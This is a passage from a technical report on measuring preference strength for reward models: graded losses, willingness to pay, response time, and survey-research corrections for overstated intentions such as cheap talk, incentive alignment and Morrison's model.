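One version set the margin m to 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". If the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31 without a margin but 2.13 with a margin of 3, so training pushes the scores further apart. Meta found that the margin could improve accuracy on helpfulness, especially when the two responses clearly differed. It later dropped the margin because the gains shrank as the data grew, according to *The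 Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which describes an earlier NVIDIA dataset of 7,118 pairs, introduced a different formula:

scaled loss = −m · log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The weight m on a pair's loss is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Giving a "much better" pair a weight of 3 has the same effect as including it three times. The pair counts for more when the reward model cannot fit every label, but the preferred response does not need a larger lead in score.

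The scaled loss can reverse a ranking when people disagree. Suppose 60% of annotators find A slightly better and 40% find B much better. The ordinary loss gives A a 60% chance of winning. Under the scaled loss, the weighted votes total 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for B, so A's chance falls to 33%. This result is sensible if the grades are accurate, but it also means a minority could win by exaggerating.

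The NVIDIA researchers trained a reward model with each of the three losses, starting from the same language model, and compared them on RewardBench. The models trained with the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5%, and the model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7%. Compared with the ordinary loss, the scaled loss raised accuracy on difficult chat prompts from 80.3% to 83.5% but lowered accuracy on reasoning from 97.9% to 96.0%.

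Afsharrad and colleagues made a broader comparison, with three base models and two NVIDIA datasets, and also tested two other methods. Soft labels convert each grade into a probability. Learned cut-offs treat the grades as ranges of an underlying lead, s, with the cut-offs estimated during training. If the cut-off for a grade is ζ, an annotator gives that grade or a stronger one with probability σ(s − ζ). For example, with cut-offs of 1.5 for "better" and 3 for "much better", a lead of 2 gives a 62% chance of at least "better" and a 27% chance of "much better".

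The table averages their results over the six combinations of model and dataset. RM-Bench is another benchmark for reward models.

| Method | Who sets the value of each grade | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin loss | The developer | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Scaled loss | The developer | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft labels | The developer | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Learned cut-offs (same for both responses) | The training data | 78.5% | 63.8% |

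The scaled loss scored higher than the margin loss in five of the six combinations on RewardBench but lower in four of the six on RM-Bench, so neither is clearly better. Learned cut-offs had the highest averages but did not always score highest.

This comparison did not include the ordinary loss, so it does not show how much the grades add. In a separate test with one model and one dataset, replacing the ordinary loss with learned cut-offs reduced errors on RewardBench from 433 to 282. The average score gap in those errors also fell by 87%, but this is harder to interpret because the two methods may put scores on different scales.

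Learned cut-offs partly correct for overstatement. If all annotators use "much better" too freely, the cut-off for that grade can fall while the leads stay the same. But a single set of cut-offs cannot correct for some annotators exaggerating more than others.

With the other methods, the developer's numbers are largely arbitrary. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes INF-ORM, a dataset in which GPT-4o gave each pair one of three grades, valued at 1, 3 and 10. A developer cannot tell from the grades whether a "much better" response is worth three slight improvements or ten.

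Annotators also find it hard to agree on how much better one response is. In HelpSteer2-Preference, their raw answers had a weighted kappa of only 0.489. The raw figure is a better guide to how reliably one person can grade a pair than the 0.843 measured after filtering.

Lambert writes that the most common practice is to discard the grades and keep only which response was chosen and which was rejected, and that no way of using preference strength has become standard. At NVIDIA, however, Wang and colleagues used the scaled loss again with HelpSteer3-Preference.

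### Stated probabilities

Asking for probabilities directly, as Juster's purchase scale did, would spare a developer from inventing a value for each grade. Soft labels look similar but work differently. The developer assigns each grade a probability, p, such as 0.95 for the strongest grade and 0.65 for the weakest. The loss for a lead of d is then:

soft-label loss = −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d)

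This loss is smallest when d = log[p/(1 − p)], which gives a lead of 2.9 for the strongest grade and 0.6 for the weakest. Annotators don't state these probabilities themselves, so the poor results for soft labels are not evidence against asking annotators for them directly.

The wording of a direct question would matter a great deal. "How likely is it that A is better?" measures certainty, so an annotator could answer 99% for both the spelling error and the medical error. Juster instead asked about buying, which requires giving something up. A comparable question for AI responses might be "How likely would you be to wait a minute for response A if you could have response B now?" A developer could later check the answers by offering users that choice. This idea is an analogy from purchase research, and the soft-label experiments do not test it.

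### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Unlike grades, these amounts can be compared as ratios, because $5 is worth five times as much as $1.

Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, made more than 25,000 judgements on conversations from two existing datasets. Some labellers valued each improvement in money, while others valued it relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Labellers reported that this took about 6–10% longer than only choosing the better response.

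Two examples suggest that the answers were meaningful. A pair in which the worse response was only the text "#NAME?" received a value of 6.34, while a pair of accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family", one more formal and informative than the other, received 0.13.

If w is the stated value of moving from response A to response B, the training objective is to minimise the squared error:

loss = [r(B) − r(A) − w]²

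If w is 5 and the reward model gives B a lead of 3, the loss is 4. The loss is zero when the lead is exactly 5, so the labels set the size of the lead as well as its direction. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with accurate values for every prompt and pair of responses, a reward model trained this way results in the model the developer would most prefer.

They then applied the same objective to direct preference optimisation. This reduced the squared error in predicting the stated values on held-out pairs by 55.92% compared with training on choices alone. The values therefore contain a consistent signal that the choices lack. But the test is limited because only one of the two models was trained on stated values.

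A second test used choices between whole models. The models in each pair differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which one they preferred overall. Training on stated values favoured the preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases, and training on choices did so in 83.29%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 91.67% and 33.33%, which add up to more than 100% because either model counted as correct in a tie. The labellers had also provided the values, so the result shows that their statements were consistent with each other but doesn't show that they matched any behaviour.

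In a simulation, training on exact differences in reward raised the average reward 50% more than training on choices did. This is a best case, since human answers contain errors. The most realistic test used the human values to train Mistral-7B, a small language model:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on stated values |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated value | 52.8% | 56.7% |
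| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, when the difference is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, when the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Stated values hardly changed overall accuracy, but they raised it on differences of substance and lowered it on differences of style, as a measure of intensity should. However, the same AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged both how important a difference was and whether it was one of style or substance. The gain on Arena Hard amounts to only about ten of its 500 prompts.

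The results also depended heavily on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, overall accuracy was 50.0% for choices and 65.0% for stated values. With a stronger penalty, it was 34.0% for both, worse than guessing. Stated values did at least as well as choices in every setting, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

### Whether stated values measure what matters

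The proof assumes that a dollar is worth the same however much a person has already spent. Comparing amounts between people also requires assuming that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. A student might offer $1 for a medical correction when a richer person would offer $20, even if both care about it equally.

Whitfill and Slocum reduce this problem by dividing each labeller's values by the standard deviation of that labeller's values. This works if all labellers see a similar mix of pairs and care equally about them overall. But suppose one labeller sees mostly medical errors and gives values with a standard deviation of $10, while another sees mostly spelling errors and gives values with a standard deviation of $0.50. After the adjustment, a $10 medical correction and a $0.50 spelling correction both have a value of 1.

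Five labellers are enough to show that the method can work, but probably not to produce reliable values. Only one person valued each pair in the training data, so mistakes could not be averaged out. On a small separate set, the labellers agreed about 67% of the time. Squared error also makes large mistakes very influential, since missing a value by 6 units adds 36 times as much to the loss as missing it by 1.

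Five people also cannot represent a large user population. Whitfill and Slocum partly avoid this objection by treating the developer's preferences as the target. But the labellers then have to know what the developer values and imagine paying for answers to questions they did not ask. Their bonuses depended on agreement, which may also have encouraged them to guess what others would say.

Finally, labellers stated hypothetical amounts and did not have to pay them. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research to argue that hypothetical and real amounts do not differ greatly. If a labeller exaggerates uniformly, for example by doubling every amount, the standard deviation doubles too, so the adjustment removes the error. It would not remove uneven exaggeration, such as a labeller overstating only the value of safety improvements.

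### Response time

Measuring response time doesn't require asking labelers an extra question. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) cites psychological experiments in which people decided faster when they had a stronger preference.

A common explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it is strong enough to settle the choice. In the version used in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), the evidence starts at 0 and drifts at a speed equal to the score difference, d. The person chooses A if the evidence reaches +½ and B if it reaches −½. This leads to two formulas:

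- Probability of choosing A = σ(d), as in the Bradley-Terry model
- Average decision time = tanh(d/2) / (2d)

The time is in the model's own units, and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. When the lead rises from 3 to 6, the probability of choosing A rises only from 95% to 99.8%, but the average time falls by 45%. Response time can therefore distinguish between strong preferences that lead to almost the same choices.

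The model assumes that people decide quickly because they care more. With AI responses, they may decide quickly because the difference is easy to see. An annotator could spot a spelling error in seconds but need several minutes to find a dangerous error in medical advice, so the model could rank the spelling correction as more important.

Response time also includes the time spent reading. In the laboratory study *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), data on timing and attention helped to predict the preferences of 30 people choosing between mobile phone contracts. Each contract was described by a fixed set of criteria, whereas AI responses can differ greatly in length and difficulty, which affects response time whatever the reader prefers.

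ResponseRank tries to limit these problems by using only the order of response times within a group of similar comparisons. It works as follows:

1. Group the comparisons, for example by annotator, so that a fast reader's times are never compared with a slow reader's.
2. Within each group, rank the comparisons from fastest to slowest.
3. Add an artificial item with a fixed lead of 0 at the bottom of the ranking.
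4. Train the reward model so that the leads of the chosen responses follow this order.

The fourth step uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which each item wins against all those below it. For two comparisons with leads s₁ (faster) and s₂ (slower), the probability of the ranking is:

P = exp(s₁) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1] × exp(s₂) / [exp(s₂) + 1]

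If the faster comparison has a lead of 2 and the slower one a lead of 1, this probability is 49%. If the leads are swapped, it is 22%. Training therefore favours a larger lead for the faster comparison, without assuming how much larger. The artificial item keeps the leads positive. A group with only one comparison gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so a developer can mix in labels that have no response time.

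In simulations, ResponseRank needed 61–83% as much data as the ordinary loss to perform equally well. Kaufmann and colleagues generated the simulated response times from the true differences in value, so the result shows only that the method works if response times reflect those differences.

Response time did poorly on MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 crowdworkers and four annotations for each pair. The recorded times may have included answering other questions about each pair, which would have hidden any link with preference strength.

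The same method can rank comparisons by other signals. Ranking them by the grades "slight" and "clear" raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Ranking them by agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points.

However, annotators can all agree that one response is better even when the difference is small. All four would probably prefer the response without the spelling error, for example. The gain is more likely to come from giving less weight to doubtful labels than from measuring how much better one response is. Benchmarks of this kind test only whether a reward model ranks the better response first, so a higher benchmark result does not show that the gaps between the model's scores are right.

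Kaufmann and colleagues propose testing the predicted gaps between responses directly by correlating their sizes with the sizes of the true gaps, ignoring which response is better. ResponseRank improved this correlation in simulations. Real preference data rarely include true values, so the test usually can't be done exactly outside a simulation.

### Choosing a measure

| Measure | Extra cost | Comparability between people | Vulnerability to overstatement |
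|---|---|---|---|
| Graded labels | Very low | Poor, because people use the grades differently | High, although learned cut-offs can absorb exaggeration that everyone shares |
| Stated probabilities | Probably low | Good if the question names a specific act | High, but a developer can check the answers against behaviour |
| Willingness to pay | About 6–10% more time | Moderate, because the unit is shared but budgets differ | High, although rescaling removes uniform exaggeration |
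| Response time | Almost none | Poor, so it is safer to compare times within one person | Low, but it may measure how easy the choice was |

Willingness to pay is the best-supported measure of how strongly labellers prefer one AI response to another, although the evidence comes from a small number of labellers. Response time is not yet reliable enough to use for this purpose.

A developer could combine two of the measures by collecting grades for every pair and stated amounts for a random sample. The average amount for each grade could then replace the arbitrary numbers in the scaled loss. For example, if people said they would pay an average of $0.20 for "slightly better", $0.50 for "better" and $2.40 for "much better", the weights would be 1, 2.5 and 12 instead of 1, 2 and 3. This would cost much less than asking for an amount every time. But if people exaggerate the largest amounts most,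 the error would affect every pair graded "much better".

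## Reducing overstatement while the question is asked

Whitfill and Slocum justify training on hypothetical willingness to pay by citing a meta-analysis for their claim that answers with and without real payment are "not majorly dissimilar". If that claim is wrong, a reward model trained on stated amounts could learn any exaggeration in them that rescaling does not remove.

### How much people overstate

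Economists measure hypothetical bias by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they pay when the offer is real. If the average stated amount is $20 and the average payment is $10, the ratio of stated to actual payment is 2.

*What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) combined such comparisons from 29 studies. *Explaining Disparities between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values* (Little and Berrens, 2004) enlarged that dataset. The meta-analysis that Whitfill and Slocum cite is *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005). *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 77 studies of products and services that companies sell.

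| Meta-analysis | Comparisons | Ratio of stated to real amounts |
|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 174, for public and private goods | About 3 |
| Little and Berrens | List and Gallet's, plus newer ones | About 3.1 |
| Murphy and colleagues | 83, for public and private goods | Mean 2.60, median 1.35 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 115, for private goods | Average 1.21 |

Most experiments show modest overstatement, but a few extreme results account for much of the disagreement. The ten largest ratios in Murphy and colleagues' data average 10.3, while the other 73 average 1.54. Murphy and colleagues could not find a pattern in the extreme cases.

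The meta-analyses also selected different studies. List and Gallet included questions about how much money people would accept to give something up. Two very high ratios for such questions came from a study that used an auction for the real amounts but an open question for the hypothetical ones. Murphy and colleagues excluded these questions and required the same method for both amounts. List and Gallet found more overstatement for public goods, such as a nature reserve, than for private ones, which may partly explain why Schmidt and Bijmolt's figure is lower. In Murphy and colleagues' data, this difference appeared in some statistical models but not in others.

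Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people made choices than when they named an amount. Schmidt and Bijmolt found about 10 percentage points more bias when researchers inferred an amount from choices between products than when they asked about the amount directly. These findings could both be right, because a question such as "Would you buy this for $5?" counts as a choice in Murphy and colleagues' analysis and as a direct question in Schmidt and Bijmolt's.

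Whitfill and Slocum's claim fits the median of 1.35 much better than the mean of 2.60. But the average ratio matters less for a reward model than whether the ratio is constant, because Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. *An addendum to: a meta-analysis of hypothetical bias* (Stefani, Scarpa and Lombardi, 2014) found that the standard deviation of real amounts was typically about 0.6 times that of stated amounts. Experiments with more overstatement also tended to have a bigger difference in spread. This is roughly what would happen if people multiplied every amount by the same factor, in which case rescaling would remove most of the error.

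Overstatement that grows with the amount would be more harmful, and Murphy and colleagues found that it does grow. Their simplest formula is:

ln(real amount) = 0.199 + 0.498 × ln(stated amount) + 0.046 × [ln(stated amount)]²

The formula from Murphy and colleagues predicts that a stated $1 corresponds to a real $1.22, and a stated $10 to a real $4.90. If labels followed the same formula, a medical correction with ten times the stated value of a spelling correction would really be worth about four times as much. The formula compares averages from different experiments, so it is only a rough guide to one person's answers. Murphy and colleagues also write that a stated $10 needs almost no correction, which contradicts the formula.

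Whitfill and Slocum's claim is therefore reasonable for a typical experiment, but it does not justify assuming that large stated amounts are accurate. People in these experiments could also receive what they were valuing, whereas annotators usually have no use for the responses they compare.

### Warning people about the bias

Murphy and colleagues found nine studies that compared groups with and without a remedy, such as a warning, a reminder about the respondent's budget or an adjustment for uncertainty. In every study, the average ratio was lower with the remedy. The mean across studies fell from 5.42 to 1.59 and the median from 2.66 to 1.18. These results are encouraging, but they combine very different remedies. In a regression on the wider data, the benefit also lost statistical significance when Murphy and colleagues replaced a variable for student participants with one for group settings.

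The simplest remedy is to warn respondents before asking the question, a method economists call cheap talk. A script explains that people tend to overstate what they would pay and asks respondents to answer as if the payment were real. In *Unbiased Value Estimates for Environmental Goods* (1999), Cummings and Taylor found that a long script of this kind brought hypothetical votes on donations into line with real ones.

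*Do Explicit Warnings Eliminate the Hypothetical Bias in Elicitation Procedures?* (List, 2001) tested a warning in auctions of sports cards. The warning reduced overstatement among ordinary collectors but not among professional dealers, who knew the market. A warning might also fail with experienced annotators, because they have already developed habits for answering.

In a labelling interface, the warning could appear above the question about intensity: "People often say 'much better' when the difference would hardly matter to them. Choose it only if you would be annoyed to get the other response." A developer should compare this interface with one without the warning. If the warning makes annotators choose "much better" less often for spelling errors and medical errors alike, it has changed how they use the scale without making their ratings more informative.

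### Making the answers count

People have less reason to exaggerate if their answers could affect what happens. Economists call this consequentiality. Carson, Groves and List (2014) tested it by varying the chance that a vote on a payment would be binding. People voted much the same way whenever there was some chance, but differently when there was none. But in an earlier experiment by Cummings and Taylor (1998), the chance had to be high before votes resembled those in a real referendum.

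People may not answer honestly even when their answers have consequences. For example, someone who wants a park but expects others to pay for it has a reason to exaggerate its value.

Preference labels already have consequences because developers train AI systems on them. Developers could tell annotators this in the interface, but doing so may distort the labels in a new way. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cite research in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training a system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. For example, an annotator who enjoys a sarcastic reply might reject it to teach the system not to be sarcastic. A developer may want such labels for a safety policy, but not for measuring what users enjoy.

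### Asking how sure people are

Another remedy is to ask respondents how certain they are, and then count an unsure "yes" as a "no". This assumes that people who overstate are often unsure of their answers.

Champ and colleagues (1997), in *Using Donation Mechanisms to Value Nonuse Benefits from Public Goods*, asked people about donating to remove old roads near the Grand Canyon. More people said they would donate than donated when the request was real. The two figures matched when the researchers counted only people who rated their certainty at 10 out of 10. In a later study of wind power, however, Champ and Bishop (2001) found that the best cut-off was 8. Both studies needed real donations to find the cut-off, so a developer with no real behaviour to compare labels with would have to guess it.

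The remedy also needs to be adapted for preference labels. An unsure "yes" to a donation can be counted as a "no", but it would make no sense to recode an annotator's narrow preference for A as a preference for B. The interface could instead ask "How sure are you that you would still choose A tomorrow?", and researchers could treat unsure labels as ties or give them less weight.

However, an annotator may be unsure because two greetings are equally good or because a medical question is hard. Giving every unsure label less weight would remove noise from the greetings but also discard scarce information about medicine. A separate "I can't judge this" option would let the developer send the medical pair to an expert.

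### Paying out on a random choice

A researcher can also give answers consequences by acting on one of them, chosen at random at the end because acting on all of them would be expensive. Respondents do not know which answer will count, so they have a reason to take every one seriously. Marketing researchers call this incentive alignment.

For stated amounts, a common version is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery, which Schmidt and Bijmolt describe:

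1. The respondent states the most they would pay.
2. The researcher draws a price at random.
3. If the price is no higher than the stated amount, the respondent buys the item at the drawn price. Otherwise there is no sale.

Suppose the item is worth $2 to someone. If they state $5 and the price is $4, they buy it and lose $2. If they state $1 and the price is $1.50, they don't buy it and miss a gain of $0.50. The statement affects whether they buy but not what they pay, so stating the true value is the best strategy.

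The same principle works for choices. *Crossing incentive alignment and adaptive designs in choice-based conjoint* (Sablotny-Wackershauser, Lichters and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier tests, including a 2005 experiment by Ding and colleagues in which people chose repeatedly between Chinese dinners. Some participants knew they would receive one of the dinners they chose. Their answers predicted their later choice from a menu of 20 dinners 48% of the time, compared with 26% for people who made hypothetical choices.

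Later gains were often smaller. In a study of camcorders, a payout raised accuracy from 29% to 35% for a choice made in the same session, but for a choice made two weeks later, accuracy was 32% with or without one. In one test with movie streaming, accuracy was already 90% without a payout, and it was 89% with one.

Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues tested whether payouts still help when the questionnaire adapts to the respondent. In their adaptive version, respondents first put together their ideal product, with a price for each feature. They then said which similar products they would consider, and chose among those in a knockout tournament. In most of the experiments, they finally rated how likely they were to buy some of the products.

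In one experiment, 422 people answered questions about food processors and had a 1-in-30 chance of winning one. They all then made further choices that could determine what they received. The table shows how often the questionnaire correctly predicted these choices, averaged over three tasks with 6 to 10 products.

| Questionnaire | Hypothetical answers | Answers with a possible payout |
|---|---|---|
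| Fixed | 22.5% | 32.4% |
| Adaptive | 37.6% | 45.7% |

The payout and the adaptive version each helped, and combining them worked best. In an experiment with fitness trackers, adding a payout that participants had only a 1% chance of winning raised the accuracy of the adaptive version from 36.2% to 45.2%. Earlier attempts to combine payouts with other improvements, such as realistic pictures, produced no extra gain.

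However, payouts did not significantly improve predictions of how people ranked the food processors. The later choices were also made in the same session, so they do not show what people would buy weeks afterwards. This kind of accuracy measures whether answers identify the right product, not whether people exaggerate its value, so the results are more relevant to which response an annotator picks than to how strongly the annotator prefers it.

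Payouts suit users who label responses to their own requests. A chat service could show two replies and continue the conversation from the one the user picks. To measure how strong the preference is, it could show a short preview of each reply, give the user a small credit and run the lottery for access to the better one. But paid annotators have no use for the replies, so their honest bid would be zero whether a reply corrected a spelling mistake or a medical error.

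An adaptive interface could ask users what they need, discard unsuitable replies and then have them compare the rest. This would produce informative labels for good replies but few for bad ones, which a reward model also has to recognise.

### Training annotators and rewording the question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues provide some of the most relevant direct evidence that an interface can change preference labels. Their participants compared short routes in a simple delivery game, in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers knew what participants were supposed to value because they had taught everyone these rules first.

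A person could judge a route by the "partial return" model, which adds up the points within the route, or by the "regret" model, which measures how far the route's decisions fall short of the best possible ones. A route that collects a coin but turns away from the destination may be the better choice under partial return but the worse one under regret. The researchers tried to get people to judge routes by one model or the other.

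| Change to the task | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant number for each route | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it in one game and collecting labels in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No significant change |

Showing the numbers is impractical outside an experiment because the developer would already need to know the right scores. Training was the most effective practical method, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game exhausted people.

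The rewording replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game with random events, neither new question significantly moved people towards its intended model. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" significantly moved people towards a different model from the one intended. A developer has to test a new question because its effect may not match its wording.

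These groups were small, and choosing a route is very different from judging a chatbot's reply. Most reward models for chatbots score one reply at a time, which largely removes the difference between the two models. The difference matters more for AI agents that take many steps. For example, one agent might fix a program by luck, while another investigates the fault sensibly but runs out of time. Asking an annotator for "the better attempt" doesn't make clear which to choose.

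### What annotators believe about the AI

Labels can also depend on what annotators think the AI system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) tested this with videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, one faster and one more cautious, and was told the answers would help improve the car.

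Participants who saw the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who saw good driving (p = 0.015, 46 people per group). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The researchers analysed only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, so the result may not hold for less certain labels.

Favouring caution can be reasonable, because a fast route beside a cliff suits a skilled driver but not a clumsy one, and training may leave the car clumsy. In a separate simulation, Dandekar and colleagues used computer-generated labels instead of human ones to train an agent to reach a goal on a small grid while avoiding cliffs. An agent that acted randomly half the time earned an average of −7.36 points with labels based on that rate, and −8.45 with labels based on the assumption that it never acted randomly. But an agent that acted randomly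 a tenth of the time earned more with labels based on that same assumption (3.11 points) than with labels based on the true rate (1.47).

Annotators of chatbot replies could have similar beliefs. Someone who thinks an AI model usually invents its sources might prefer a reply without any, even when the other reply's sources are real. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators what the current model does before they label. The examples should be representative, because a developer who hid the model's failures would be manipulating the labels. For a chatbot, the developer could show a random sample of recent replies with their errors marked.

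### Conforming to a model or reporting what people value

An interface can make labels fit a model better without making them more accurate. If a developer told annotators always to choose the longer reply, the annotators would agree almost perfectly and a reward model could easily predict their labels, but the labels would contain no information about which replies people value.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to change how people turn their values into choices, without changing the values themselves. But labels that fit a preference model better do not always produce a better reward function. Training people to follow the partial return model made their labels fit it much more closely, yet the reward functions learned from those labels led to worse routes than those learned from untrained people's labels. The researchers attribute this to a technical weakness of the partial return model.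 They could detect the problem only because they knew the game's true scores, and no such scores exist for most AI responses.

Training annotators to conform makes sense when their labels extend the developer's own policy, in Coyne's sense, since they should then apply that policy and set their own tastes aside. But if the labels are supposed to be evidence of what users want, the same training could remove that evidence.

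A developer can run an experiment on users to test whether an interface makes labels more accurate or teaches people to conform. Each user would be randomly assigned one of several interfaces and use it to label replies to their own requests. Later, they would make a choice with real consequences, such as spending a limited credit on one of two replies. If an interface increases agreement between labels but does not improve the prediction of these later choices, it has probably taught people to conform.

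## Correcting intention scores with purchase records

Even with a better question, respondents may overstate how likely they are to buy, so market researchers also correct the answers afterwards, using records of what earlier respondents bought. The simplest corrections assign the same probability of buying to everyone who chose the same answer. The most detailed ones estimate a separate probability for each household from its answer and circumstances.

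### Fixed weights for each answer

A standard survey question offers five answers, from "definitely will not buy" to "definitely will buy". To forecast sales, a researcher can give each answer a conversion weight, which is the share of people giving that answer whom the researcher expects to buy.

Published weights vary widely. Hoover, in *How do we transform responses (1-5) into probabilities (0-100%)?*, lists the default weights in Enginius, a marketing program: 50% for "definitely", 20% for "probably" and 0% for the other answers. An example from Q Research Software uses 100%, 50% and 0%. If 10% of respondents answer "definitely" and 30% answer "probably", the forecasts are far apart:

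- Enginius: 10% × 0.5 + 30% × 0.2 = 11%
- Q: 10% × 1 + 30% × 0.5 = 25%

Hoover calls the Enginius weights "probably acceptable guesses" and adds that even "definitely" rarely deserves more than 65%.

Jamieson and Bass (1989) compared ways of adjusting intentions to predict first purchases of new products. Morwitz notes their finding that 70% to 90% of market research suppliers' clients regularly used purchase intentions. Jamieson and Bass also described several sets of conversion weights then in use. Armstrong and colleagues point out that such weights work for a new product only if similar products have similar conversion rates.

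An analyst who sets weights from the ordinary meaning of words like "likely" may also misread the answers. Brownback (2026), in *Do Survey Response Scales Accurately Measure Customer Intentions?*, reports that people take "unlikely" to mean a higher chance than researchers might assume, and "likely" to mean a lower one. A weight of 0% is especially risky for products that people often buy without planning to. In Juster's experiment, a weight of 0% for "no" would have missed nearly half of the car purchases.

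### Weights from earlier purchases

A company that surveyed people last year and knows what they bought can use last year's conversion rates as its weights. This corrects both exaggeration and understatement if the conversion rates stay the same.

The company also has to decide how many groups to divide the answers into. A separate rate for each answer keeps more information, but each rate then depends on fewer people. Armstrong and colleagues cite Morwitz and Schmittlein (1992), who forecast more accurately with two rates, one for everyone who intended to buy and one for everyone else.

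Conversion rates do not show why people fail to do what they said they would. If the rate for "probably" falls from 40% to 30%, the company can't tell whether people are answering more carelessly or changing their minds more often.

### Morrison's model

Morrison's model in *Purchase Intentions and Purchase Behavior* (1979) attributes the gap between intentions and purchases to random error in the answers, changes of intention before the purchase, and a constant bias. An invented example shows how the model applies to someone who gives a score of 8 out of 10.

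The first step deals with unreliable answers. The model assumes that each person has a true probability of buying, p, and treats their score as the number of heads in ten tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Someone with a true probability of 60% would score between 4 and 8 about 90% of the time.

True probabilities differ between people, and the model describes them with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Suppose that a is 1 and b is 4. The average true probability is then 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20, and only one person in 625 has a true probability above 0.80. A score of 8 is therefore much more likely to come from someone with a lower probability who happened to score high. The best estimate of the true probability is:

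(a + score) / (a + b + 10) = (1 + 8) / (1 + 4 + 10) = 0.60

This is the same as giving the person's answer (0.80) a weight of two thirds and the population average (0.20) a weight of one third. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it pulls extreme answers towards the average.

The second step allows for changes of intention. Suppose that 30% of people draw a new intention at random from the same population before they have the chance to buy. Their new intentions average 0.20, so the estimate becomes:

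0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.48

Neither step changes the average for the whole population, which is still 0.20. If only 15% of people buy, the 5-point difference is the constant bias, and the third step subtracts it from everyone's score.

| Score | After shrinkage | After changes of intention | After subtracting the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
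| 8 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

After correction, each extra point on the scale adds about 4.7 percentage points to the chance of buying, instead of the 10 that the scale implies. The model can therefore explain why some people who mark 0 still buy and many who mark 10 do not, even if nobody exaggerates. But it keeps the answers in the same order, so a similar correction to a reward model's scores would not change any rankings.

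Purchase records alone cannot separate the first two steps, because unreliable answers and changes of intention both flatten the line. A repeat test, which asks the same people twice, can separate them. Under the model's assumptions, the weight of two thirds equals the correlation between the two sets of answers, if people's true intentions have not changed in between. Kalwani and Silk (1982), in *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures*, ran such a test with ideas for new products and found levels of reliability consistent with the model.

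The model also implies that adding points to a scale makes it more reliable, which the poor results of the eleven-point "Plan-o-meter" call into question.

Kalwani and Silk corrected a minor error in one of Morrison's original equations, so deriving the formulas from the assumptions, as above, is safer than copying them from the 1979 article.

For a forecast of total sales, the model reduces to a very simple rule, because shrinkage and random changes leave the average alone. Armstrong and colleagues used the following version:

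share that will buy = average intention this year − last year's bias

If the average intention was 20% last year and 15% of people bought, the bias was 5 points. An average intention of 24% this year then gives a forecast of 19%. The rule can forecast negative sales when few people intend to buy. This sometimes happened when Armstrong and colleagues applied it to the Conference Board's survey data, and they replaced the negative forecasts with zero.

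### Changes to the model

Kalwani and Silk reanalysed several sets of purchase data and found that a straight line suited durable goods but not branded packaged goods. The data for packaged goods showed a threshold, so they suggested a line with a bend. In a hypothetical case, 5% of people buy at every score up to 6, and the rate then rises by 10 points per score to reach 45% at a score of 10. A straight line from the rate at 0 to the rate at 10 would predict that 25% of people with a score of 5 will buy, five times the actual rate.

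The Enginius weights have a similar bend, since they stay at zero for the three lowest answers and then rise, so they may suit packaged goods better than cars. However, Kalwani and Silk compared durable goods in general with particular brands of packaged goods. The bend could come from asking about a brand rather than from the type of product.

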